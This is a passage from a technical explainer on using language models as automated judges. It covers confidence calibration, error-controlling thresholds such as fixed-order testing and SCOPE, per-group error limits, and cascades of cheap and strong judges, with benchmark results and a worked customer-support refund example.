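| GPT-6 Astra | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.831 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.840 | 0.607 | 0.803 |

GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence is about as uninformative as what Jung and colleagues got from GPT-4-turbo. GPT-6's is better than Jev's on all three benchmarks. The old advice to distrust stated confidence is therefore out of date for the strongest models, but it still applies to some cheap ones, which operators would most like to use as a first judge. Recent models also differ widely on difficult cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence distinguishes errors from correct verdicts about as well as GPT-6's on RewardBench, but it is only modestly better than chance on JudgeBench.

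### What another order or another run adds

Reversing the two answers changed Jev's verdict on 3.7% of RewardBench pairs and 11.1% of JudgeBench pairs. The figures for GPT-6 were 1.5% and 0.9%. Of the 95 pairs on which Jev's verdict changed, 92 had a confidence below 0.9 in the first order, so a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated them anyway. Averaging the two orders left Jev's error ranking about the same (AUROC went from 0.863 to 0.858).

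Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict less often than Jev on RewardBench, but 52% of its changes across the two benchmarks came at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Averaging raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905. The second call is worth paying for if a judge changes its verdict while confident, and running a few hundred pairs in both orders is enough to find out whether it does.

Repeating the same request revealed almost nothing about Jev's errors. The researchers sent 48 cases two more times each, and none of the 96 repeats changed the verdict. At Jev's average error rates, six or seven of those verdicts would have been wrong, but a signal based on repetition would have shown full confidence in all 48. Rewording the instructions changed four of the 48 verdicts, so varied prompts may reveal more than plain repeats.

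### Moving a signal to another task or format

An operator who finds that confidence runs too high can correct it with temperature scaling. For two labels, the corrected confidence $q_T$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q_T}{1-q_T}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $q$ is the original confidence and the temperature $T$ is fitted to labelled cases. A value above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and a value below 1 pushes it towards 1.

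Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for Jev on each benchmark, using 32 to 64 cases, and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. At 4.45, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.74. An operator who used the HaluEval temperature on another task and kept a threshold of 0.80 would accept only verdicts with an original confidence above about 0.998.

The correction was unreliable even on new cases from the same benchmark. Li and colleagues measured its effect with negative log-likelihood, a score that penalises confident errors heavily and for which lower is better. The score improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval, but worsened from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. The small fitting samples are a plausible cause.

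In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied such transfers more broadly, with 13 judges and eight kinds of task. Platt scaling, a similar correction that can also shift all the scores up or down, did harm in 34% of transfers when they fitted it on one task and applied it to another. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9%. Most of the judges were small open models and each test set had only 24 cases, so the exact rates may not hold for larger judges. The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor guide to whether a correction would transfer, so it makes more sense to label a few cases from the new task.

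The output format can also affect a verdict. Jev can answer a yes-or-no question by choosing between two labels, by giving the probability that a statement is true, or by rating on a two-level scale. A consistent judge would return the same probability in every format. On 48 cases, the probabilities from the first two formats differed by 0.055 on average and one verdict flipped, while those from the first and third differed by 0.015. These gaps are small, but a reply could still get 0.82 in one format and 0.77 in another, which are on opposite sides of a 0.80 threshold. An operator who changes the format should therefore choose the threshold again.

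### Errors above the threshold

A confidence threshold catches low-confidence errors, which are most of the errors that good judges make. With one call per pair, 21% of Jev's errors on RewardBench and 12% of its errors on JudgeBench had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would have caught the rest. The shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These shares also depend on how often each judge is confident, so they don't measure how risky the accepted verdicts are. Among JudgeBench verdicts with a reported confidence of 0.9 or higher, 6.5% of Jev's were wrong, compared with 2.0% of GPT-6's. Jev reported that much confidence on only 138 of the 350 pairs.

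Confident errors become more common when something, such as writing style, misleads the judge. Li and colleagues used RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Jev's AUROC was 0.84 when both answers had the same style and 0.76 when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Among pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate rose from 3.0% to 7.9%. In the support pipeline, a polite and well-organised reply that breaks the refund rule might mislead the judge in the same way.

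A stricter threshold still helps with misleading style, but it escalates most verdicts. With a threshold of 0.99, Jev would have escalated 76% of the elaborate-style pairs and been wrong on only 5 of the 354 it accepted. Missing information can be a worse problem than misleading style. Li and colleagues asked three judges, without giving them any reference text, whether 200 general chatbot responses contained false claims. Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and its AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold would have helped. Average confidence was still 0.91 for Jev, 0.94 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.96 for GPT-5.4.

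The judges did better on 400 summaries that came with the source document. Jev agreed with 69.8% of the labels on these summaries, with an AUROC of 0.689. The two samples also differed in content and in how their labels were made, so the missing reference may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests a risk for the kettle reply, because a judge that can't see the approval record may report 0.95 confidence anyway, and the pipeline would then act on the verdict. A rule that escalates any refund promise without an attached approval record would catch this case at any confidence level.

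When a model makes a confident error, other models often make the same one. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria and found that three language-model judges repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Comparing models' verdicts may therefore miss many confident errors.

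Reviewing escalated cases can't reveal these errors either, because the pipeline accepts the wrong verdicts without escalating them. To find them, the operator has to have people check a random sample of accepted verdicts. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.80 accepts 8,000 replies a day with a selective risk of 3%, or about 240 wrong verdicts a day. A random sample of 100 accepted replies would contain about three of them.

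## How can a threshold be set to keep errors below a chosen limit?

Suppose the support company decides that at most 5% of the verdicts it accepts may be wrong. To set a threshold that meets this limit, it needs a calibration sample, which is a set of labelled cases on which it can compare the judge's verdicts with people's. It doesn't need to estimate what each error costs, as it would for a threshold based on costs. A threshold that keeps errors within the limit on the sample may, by chance, fail to do so on new replies, so the company needs a safety margin.

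### Why a cut-off of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% accuracy

With perfectly calibrated confidence, escalating every verdict with a confidence below 0.9 would be stricter than a 10% limit requires. Most accepted verdicts would have a confidence above 0.9, so fewer than 10% of them would be wrong. In the earlier sample of 1,000 replies, a threshold of 0.90 gives a selective risk of 1.5%, although the judge would meet a 10% limit with no threshold.

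Many judges are overconfident, and the rule then accepts too many wrong verdicts instead. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested the rule with four open models on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. It accepted 81% to 95% of the verdicts, and 18% to 25% of those were wrong. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, only one of the four had an error rate below 10% among its accepted verdicts.

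### Why a threshold that fits the sample often fails

A more careful operator labels a sample and picks the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the limit. In the earlier sample, a limit of 5% gives a threshold of 0.70, where 45 of the 900 accepted verdicts are wrong. But the 5% is only an estimate of the true error rate. If the true rate were 5.5%, a sample of 900 would contain 45 or fewer errors about 28% of the time.

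An operator who tries many thresholds on a sample and keeps the lowest one that meets the error limit will tend to pick one where the sample happens to contain few errors, so the error rate on new cases tends to be higher. Even without this effect, if a threshold only just meets the limit on the sample, the error rate on new cases has roughly an even chance of exceeding it.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

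Jung and colleagues add a safety margin with the following procedure.

1. Choose a limit $\alpha$ on the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with people, and a failure probability $\delta$, the tolerated chance of ending up with a threshold that breaks the limit.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted verdicts $n$ in the calibration sample and the disagreements $k$ among them.
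4. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
5. If the bound is within the limit, go on to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, accept nothing.

The upper bound is the highest true rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$R^{+}=\max\{R:\ P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ \ge\ \delta\}.$$

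$\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of disagreements among $n$ independent verdicts when each has a chance $R$ of being one.

Suppose the limit is 10%, the allowed failure probability is 10%, and there are 200 accepted cases. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate of 8% is still below the limit, but the upper bound is 11.0%, so the threshold fails. The threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a sample of 200 would contain 16 or fewer disagreements about 21% of the time, but 12 or fewer only 3% of the time.

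The next table applies the procedure to the earlier sample, with a limit of 5% and the same failure probability.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.0% | pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 2.4% | pass |
| 0.80 | 800 | 24 | 3.0% | 3.9% | pass |
| 0.70 | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 6.1% | fail |

The company would therefore use 0.80 instead of 0.70, which escalates another 1,000 replies a day. Testing more thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 might reduce that increase.

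Testing many thresholds usually requires a stricter test, because each extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure removes this need. The procedure can then end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, however many thresholds follow.

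### Does it work on real preferences?

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in which each judge receives only the cases that the earlier ones passed on. They calibrate the judges in the same order and give each a third of the failure probability. If all three judges stay within the limit, so does the cascade, and the chance that at least one exceeds it is at most the sum of the three shares. The smaller share makes each test stricter, so in the example with 200 accepted cases, the test would allow at most 12 disagreements.

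The main test used TL;DR, the set of human preferences between summaries, with 500 calibration cases, a target of 90% agreement and an allowed 10% chance of missing that target. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data and counted the runs in which the accepted verdicts met the target on the test cases.

| Method | Runs that met the target | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
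| GPT-4-turbo, all verdicts accepted | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.9 | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold that just fits the sample | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Cascade, thresholds of 0.9 | 0% | 64.6% |
| Cascade, thresholds from the fixed-order test | 90.8% | 55.7% |

The fixed-order test narrowly met its guarantee. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold to fit the sample worked in about half of runs, even though its coverage was only two percentage points higher. The two approaches used different judges as well as different ways of choosing thresholds, but fitting the sample also succeeded in fewer than 90% of runs with Mistral-7B alone (54.7%) and GPT-3.5-turbo alone (79.0%).

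The cascade did similarly well on questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It met a target of 85% in 91.0% of runs at 63.2% coverage, and GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts.

### A limit that holds only on average

Badshah and colleagues presented SCOPE at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a method for judges that compare two answers, and it takes its confidence from the probabilities averaged over both orders. A threshold passes if the $k$ wrong verdicts among $n$ accepted ones satisfy

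$$k+1\ \le\ \alpha n.$$

With 200 accepted cases and a limit of 10%, SCOPE's test allows up to 19 to be wrong. The sample with 16 disagreements therefore passes, although it failed the exact test. SCOPE then uses the loosest threshold that passes, even if a stricter one failed.

The test is easier because the guarantee is weaker. Suppose 100 companies each draw a calibration sample and set their own threshold. SCOPE's guarantee concerns the average error rate over all such samples. If coverage were equal, half of the companies could have an error rate of 7% and the other half 13%, for an average of 10%. Jung and colleagues' guarantee means that about 90 or more of the companies should be within the limit. This is more useful to a company that calibrates once, because it has only one sample. An average may be enough for someone who recalibrates often and cares about the total number of errors.

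Suppose 12% of the verdicts above a threshold are truly wrong, and the sample has 200 accepted cases. By direct calculation, that threshold would pass SCOPE's test about 16% of the time and the exact test about 1.5% of the time.

In SCOPE's main experiments, Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks and split them in half 1,000 times. With a limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. Averages this close to the limit suggest that many splits exceeded it. Coverage ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, a threshold fitted to the sample gave 10% coverage, compared with SCOPE's 25%. The fitted threshold used single-order probabilities, so some of SCOPE's advantage comes from a better confidence signal.

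SCOPE's proof also has a gap. It assumes the judge will do as well on a new case, on average, as it did on the calibration cases at the chosen threshold, but the method chose that threshold because the judge did well on those cases. Suppose 15% of a judge's verdicts are wrong and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. Every threshold then has a true error rate of 15%, so with a limit of 10%, SCOPE should accept no verdicts. But there is a 20% chance that the ten most confident verdicts in the sample are all right, which is enough to satisfy SCOPE's condition. It would then accept verdicts with a true error rate of 15%.

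SCOPE adapts conformal risk control, which assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. SCOPE's loss breaks this assumption because it rises with each wrong verdict it accepts and falls with each right one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, includes an example in which the guarantee fails almost completely without the assumption. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees for losses that can move in both directions, provided the procedure is stable, which roughly means that adding the new case to the sample would hardly change the result.

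The gap matters less with a large sample. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the excess over the limit is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$ for $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ calibration cases, so quadrupling the sample halves the excess. SCOPE's experiments probably got good results because they had 1,000 calibration cases and signals that ranked errors fairly well. An operator with 100 cases and a weak signal has less reason to trust the method.

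### How many labelled cases does it take?

If none of the $n$ accepted verdicts is wrong, a threshold passes the exact test when $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. With a failure probability $\delta$ of 10%, the minimum $n$ is 22 for an error limit $\alpha$ of 10%, 45 for a limit of 5% and 230 for a limit of 1%. If one verdict is wrong, the minimum for the 1% limit rises to almost 390. A company that tolerates only 1% wrong verdicts therefore needs several hundred labels just for the cases its judge is most confident about.

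Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use the exact bound and show that coverage rises with the number of calibration cases, most steeply over the first few hundred. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, first from memory and then, if it is unsure, with web search results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 20% error limit reached 55% coverage with 200 calibration cases, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500.

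The same experiments show that an unrestricted search for thresholds can greatly reduce coverage. The judge has one threshold for each of its two passes, and the researchers choose the pair with the highest coverage from all combinations that satisfy the test. To keep the guarantee valid, they would have to divide the failure probability by the number of combinations. That correction cuts coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

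Badshah and colleagues leave the correction out of their main results because the average error rate stayed within the limit without it. They also point out that the correction is far too cautious, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. But an average doesn't show how often the error rate from a single calibration would exceed the limit. An operator can avoid the problem by fixing a short, ordered list of thresholds in advance.

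### Choosing among many candidates

SCOPE and the method of Jung and colleagues cover judges that choose between two answers. Suppose instead that the support company generates ten draft replies for each customer and asks the judge to pick the best. The judge then divides its probability among ten drafts, so a low share for the winner may only mean that several drafts are good.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how the number of candidates affects confidence. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often judgments that met the stricter threshold agreed less with people, which should never happen if agreement rises with confidence. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20.

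Their method has two stages. The first sets the length of a shortlist. For each calibration case, the researchers record the rank that the judge gave to the response people preferred. With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, they take the 90th smallest rank. If it is 3, the shortlist for each new case is the judge's top three responses. The second stage applies the fixed-order test to the judge's lead, which is the gap between its first choice and the next best on the shortlist. If the lead is too small, the judge abstains. With a limit of 10% for each stage, the accepted choices should agree with people at least 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time.

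This guarantee needs more assumptions than the two-answer version. Besides calibration cases that resemble the new ones, it requires that each case has a single best response and that the preferred response is missing from the shortlist no more often among accepted cases than among all cases. Measurements by Li, Zhou and colleagues support the last condition, but it may not hold for new data. The combined guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the limit for the shortlist holds only on average over calibration samples, while the limit for the second stage holds with high probability.

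The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest judge in the study, with ten candidates and a target of 81%. Both methods measure confidence by the same kind of lead.

| Dataset | One stage: coverage | One stage: runs that met the target | Two stages: coverage | Two stages: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 56% | 76.4% | 70% | 96.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 50% | 71.7% | 64% | 95.4% |
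| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 58% | 79.3% | 72% | 97.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 55% | 74.8% | 69% | 96.3% |

Two-stage judges also work in a cascade. On TL;DR, a cascade of three Qwen models of increasing size covered 78% of cases and met the target in 93.1% of runs, while the largest model alone covered 64%.

Disorder in the confidence scores doesn't fully explain the one-stage failures, although Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute them to it. The argument for testing in a fixed order doesn't depend on how the error rate changes from one threshold to the next, so disorder should make the test stop early and lower coverage, rather than let errors exceed the limit. Success rates well below 90% suggest that the one-stage version departed from the procedure or its assumptions in some other way. The two-stage results are encouraging even without the comparison, but the size of their advantage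 over one stage is uncertain.

### Limits on the total can hide uneven errors

All these limits apply to the accepted verdicts as a whole. Suppose that of the 800 verdicts accepted at a threshold of 0.80, 760 are "complies" with 8 errors and 40 are "violates" with 16 errors. The overall error rate is 3%, but 16 of the 40 replies the pipeline holds, or 40%, are harmless.

An operator can set a separate limit for each label. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from an open-source Python library, does this with simulated scores for a judge that looks for made-up claims. It requires at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts to be right, and allows the judge to abstain on at most 20% of cases. The procedure chose cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.50, and the judge abstains when a score falls between them. On new cases, the judge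 abstained 8% of the time and 87% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were right. With cut-offs chosen only to fit the sample, the judge never abstained and 81% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were right, which still met the target but by a smaller margin.

The same problem arises with groups of customers. Suppose 9,000 of the company's daily replies are in English and 1,000 are in Polish, and the judge is worse at Polish.

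| Language | Replies | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 7,600 | 84% | 152 | 2% |
| Polish | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 88 | 22% |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 240 | 3% |

The overall error rate meets a 5% limit, but Polish-speaking customers get far more wrong verdicts and more delays. A separate limit for Polish requires more labels, because a random calibration sample of 1,000 would contain only about 40 accepted Polish replies. Even if the judge got all 40 right, the upper bound on its error rate for accepted Polish replies would be 5.6%, which is above 5%.

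Limiting each group's error rate doesn't equalise how often each group's cases are escalated. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that keeps every group within the same error limit, but warns that a group with more errors will then have lower coverage. It recommends monitoring both coverage and errors in each group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compares each group's error rate with the rate expected from a rule that accepts the same number of images and has the same overall error rate, but ignores which group the images belong to.

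Unequal escalation can be unfair even when error rates are equal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can systematically send some groups to unaided human decision-makers while other groups get faster and more consistent decisions. Whether the escalated groups are worse off depends on the people who decide. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studies models that infer demographic groups from names, predicts that refusals will fall disproportionately on ambiguous names and on some groups. It also notes that the usual accuracy scores don't show this imbalance because they leave out refusals.

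In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), researchers gave models pairs of equally qualified job candidates whose race or gender was apparent from names, awards or memberships. The right response was to abstain. When the models had to choose, some picked minority candidates more often, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences. Forcing a verdict can introduce a group preference that abstention would have avoided, but the direction and size of that preference depend on the model. A company can't infer its own judge's preferences from such studies, so it has to count that judge's escalations and errors by group.

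### Changed cases, wrong labels and escalated work

A threshold's guarantee also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. Suppose the judge's selective risk is 12% on refund promises and 2% on everything else. If refund promises make up 10% of the accepted replies, the overall selective risk is 3%. If a sale leads to more returns and their share rises to 40%, the overall risk becomes 6%, although the judge hasn't changed.

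Some changes after calibration do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs, at a coverage of 55.4%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when many of the retrieved pages had changed, and the average error rate stayed within every limit they tested. Neither test covered the kind of change in the refund example, where the cases become much harder for the judge.

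The limit also applies to errors as the labels in the calibration sample define them. Badshah and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. On NQ-Open, with a limit of 15%, their Qwen3-14B judge had 56% coverage when another language model compared the answer with the reference. Coverage was zero when the answer had to match the reference exactly or share enough words with it, because these two methods counted many correct answers as wrong. The average error rate was within the limit in all three cases, even though the sets of labels disagree.

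In that example, the faulty labels made the judge look worse than it was, which reduces coverage. Labels that repeat the judge's mistakes are more dangerous. If the people who label the refund replies can't see the approval records either, they may agree with many of the judge's wrong verdicts, and the test will count those verdicts as correct.

None of these limits covers the cases the judge escalates. The support company would escalate about 4,400 replies a day if its judge had the same 55.7% coverage as Jung and colleagues' cascade. Reviewers may find these replies hard to judge too. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the cascade accepted, and 82% on those it didn't. If reviewers can handle only 2,000 replies a day, the company needs a limit on escalation as well as on errors, and there may be no threshold that meets both.

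## What does a second automated judgment add?

If the support company's judge escalates 4,400 replies a day and its reviewers can handle only 2,000, a second automated judgment could settle some of the escalated replies before they reach the reviewers. That judgment could come from a stronger model, or from the same model with more evidence. In both cases, it helps only where it differs from the first judgment and is more often right.

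### Where a cascade gains and loses

In the earlier sample of 1,000 replies, the first judge gets 80 wrong. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 800 of its verdicts and escalates 200. Suppose a stronger model would get 60 wrong if it judged all 1,000, with this invented breakdown:

| | Accepted (800) | Escalated (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges right | 764 | 138 |
| Only the first right | 12 | 6 |
| Only the second right | 8 | 30 |
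| Both wrong | 16 | 26 |

The cascade uses the first judge's verdicts on the accepted replies, with 24 errors, and the second judge's on the escalated ones, with 32. Its total of 56 errors is 24 fewer than the first judge's, because among the escalated replies the second judge corrects 30 errors and introduces 6. It is also 4 fewer than the second judge's own total, because among the accepted replies the first judge alone is right 12 times and the second alone 8 times. In general,

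$$\text{cascade accuracy}-\text{second judge's accuracy}=\frac{a-b}{n},$$

where $a$ counts the accepted cases that only the first judge gets right, $b$ those that only the second gets right, and $n$ all cases. No threshold can remove the 42 errors that both judges make.

Every case incurs the first judge's price $c_1$, and the share $e$ that is escalated also incurs the second judge's price $c_2$. If prices don't vary by case, the cascade costs $c_1/c_2+e$ times as much as using the second judge for everything. If the second judge is 20 times as expensive as the first and 20% of cases are escalated, the cascade costs 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 times as much. At the same prices, the cascade would cost more than the second judge alone if more than 95% of cases were escalated.

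### Jev with GPT-6 as the fallback

Li and colleagues tested this design with Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the fallback. Jev judges each pair of answers in both orders, and if its averaged confidence is below the threshold, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict. They chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before testing on 1,610 others. They later ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets. These were PPE, which pairs right and wrong answers to questions on knowledge, mathematics, code and formatting, and a part of JudgeBench with answers from a different model. For these sets they chose stricter thresholds, 0.95 and 0.99, using 100 labelled pairs from each.

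| Test pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, new answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
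| Both new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.93 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.66. This is a net gain of 15 pairs, with 17 gained on RewardBench and 2 lost on JudgeBench. The cost was higher than expected from the escalation rate because Jev escalated most on JudgeBench, which has longer inputs.

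Faulty labels may explain part of the gain. A member of the research team re-examined disputed labels in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Of the 29 pairs on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5. Some of the 17 pairs gained may therefore be pairs that GPT-6 judged correctly but the benchmark mislabelled. The result is better evidence that the cascade can match GPT-6 than that it can beat it.

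On the new sets, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The cascade closed this gap by escalating 74.2% of pairs. It cost a quarter less than GPT-6 but was barely faster, with a median of 1.87 seconds per pair against 1.91. In a live run on 510 of the earlier pairs, where Jev could decide more of them, the median was 0.27 seconds for the cascade and 2.10 for GPT-6.

A low price alone doesn't make a model a good first judge. When Li and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-4.1 mini, the cascade saved less than 2% of GPT-6's cost on JudgeBench, because the smaller model's confidence was rarely high enough for the pipeline to accept its verdict. With GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 3 Flash as the first judge, the cascade saved more than 60% on the same benchmark, but its accuracy fell 7.4 and 4.4 points below GPT-6's, respectively.

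### A threshold set relative to the fallback judge

Li and colleagues limit how much accuracy the cascade may lose compared with sending every case to the fallback judge, whereas the limits in the previous section apply to the error rate among accepted verdicts. They run both judges on a labelled sample and give each case a score $d_i$, which is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback judge is right, and 0 otherwise. Escalated cases always score 0 because the fallback judge decides them. Li and colleagues then choose the threshold that escalates the fewest cases while keeping the loss within two points.

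The simple version of the rule uses the average score $\bar d$ and requires $\bar d \geq -0.02$. The stricter version uses a lower confidence bound, which allows for the chance that the sample makes the cascade look better than it is:

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\;\geq\;-0.02.$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of labelled cases. On the 100 PPE pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost two pairs that GPT-6 alone would have got right, and gained none. The threshold passes the simple rule because the average loss is exactly two points, but fails the stricter one because the lower bound is −4.3 points. The stricter rule's caution is reasonable, because if the true loss were five points, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer losses about 12% of the time.

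Li and colleagues compared the rules by drawing 2,000 random samples from their RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, choosing a threshold on each, and testing it on the remaining pairs.

| Rule, with 96 labelled pairs | Chance of losing more than two points | Median escalation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one threshold | 44.0% | 6% |
| Lower bound, one threshold | 5.2% | 32% |
| Lower bound, a threshold for each benchmark | 0.6% | 20% |

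More labels didn't help the simple rule. With 384 labeled pairs, it exceeded the limit in half the draws, because it still picks the loosest threshold that meets the limit on the sample. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced both the risk and the escalation rate, since RewardBench needs much less escalation than JudgeBench.

In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback judge, the simple rule selected a single threshold of 0.7, based on 64 RewardBench pairs and only 32 JudgeBench pairs. On new pairs, the cascade gained 0.82 points on RewardBench but lost 4.81 on JudgeBench, where it escalated only 28.5% of cases. The combined loss was 0.12 points, so an operator who looked only at the total would have missed the drop on JudgeBench. In the support pipeline, a threshold chosen mostly on routine replies could similarly worsen judgments of refund promises.

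If the sample contains no gains or losses, the standard deviation is zero and the lower-bound formula adds no safety margin. But with a true loss of three points, 100 pairs would show no losses about 5% of the time. An exact test at the same confidence level would need 149 pairs without a loss to rule out a loss above two points. The rule also doesn't limit the cascade's error rate. If the fallback judge is wrong on 12% of cases, a cascade within two points of it may be wrong on 14%.

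### Errors that both judges make

Rao and Callison-Burch studied cascades in which the fallback judge often makes the same mistakes as the first. Their main fallback judges were fast, cheap models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of these models' verdicts repeated its error. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, the rate at which the models gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and correct label.

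Asking the models to reason more raised the share of errors they repeated to 97.2%. More expensive models from the same vendors still repeated 94.8%. The problem was less severe with Perplexity's Decider, another judge that returns only label probabilities. The fast models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

The researchers then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades on nine sets of criteria. With fast models as fallback judges, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the thresholds on the test cases. In the main runs, they chose thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, and the cascade scored below the best single judge on six of the nine sets. But on seven sets, cascades matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost.

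Shared errors explain both results. If the fallback judge would have repeated the first judge's confident errors, accepting them makes the cascade no less accurate than using the fallback judge for everything. But the cascade can beat the fallback judge only on accepted cases that the first judge gets right and the fallback judge gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found at most 14 such cases in the best cascade on each set of graded criteria.

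Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Researchers measure this with the effective number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

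*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, reports average correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are worth 1.31 independent judges and two from different families are worth 1.49, so a second judge from another family adds about half an independent vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed, and that unanimous agreement among ten of them was worth only 3.51 independent votes.

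### Why the two cascade studies disagree

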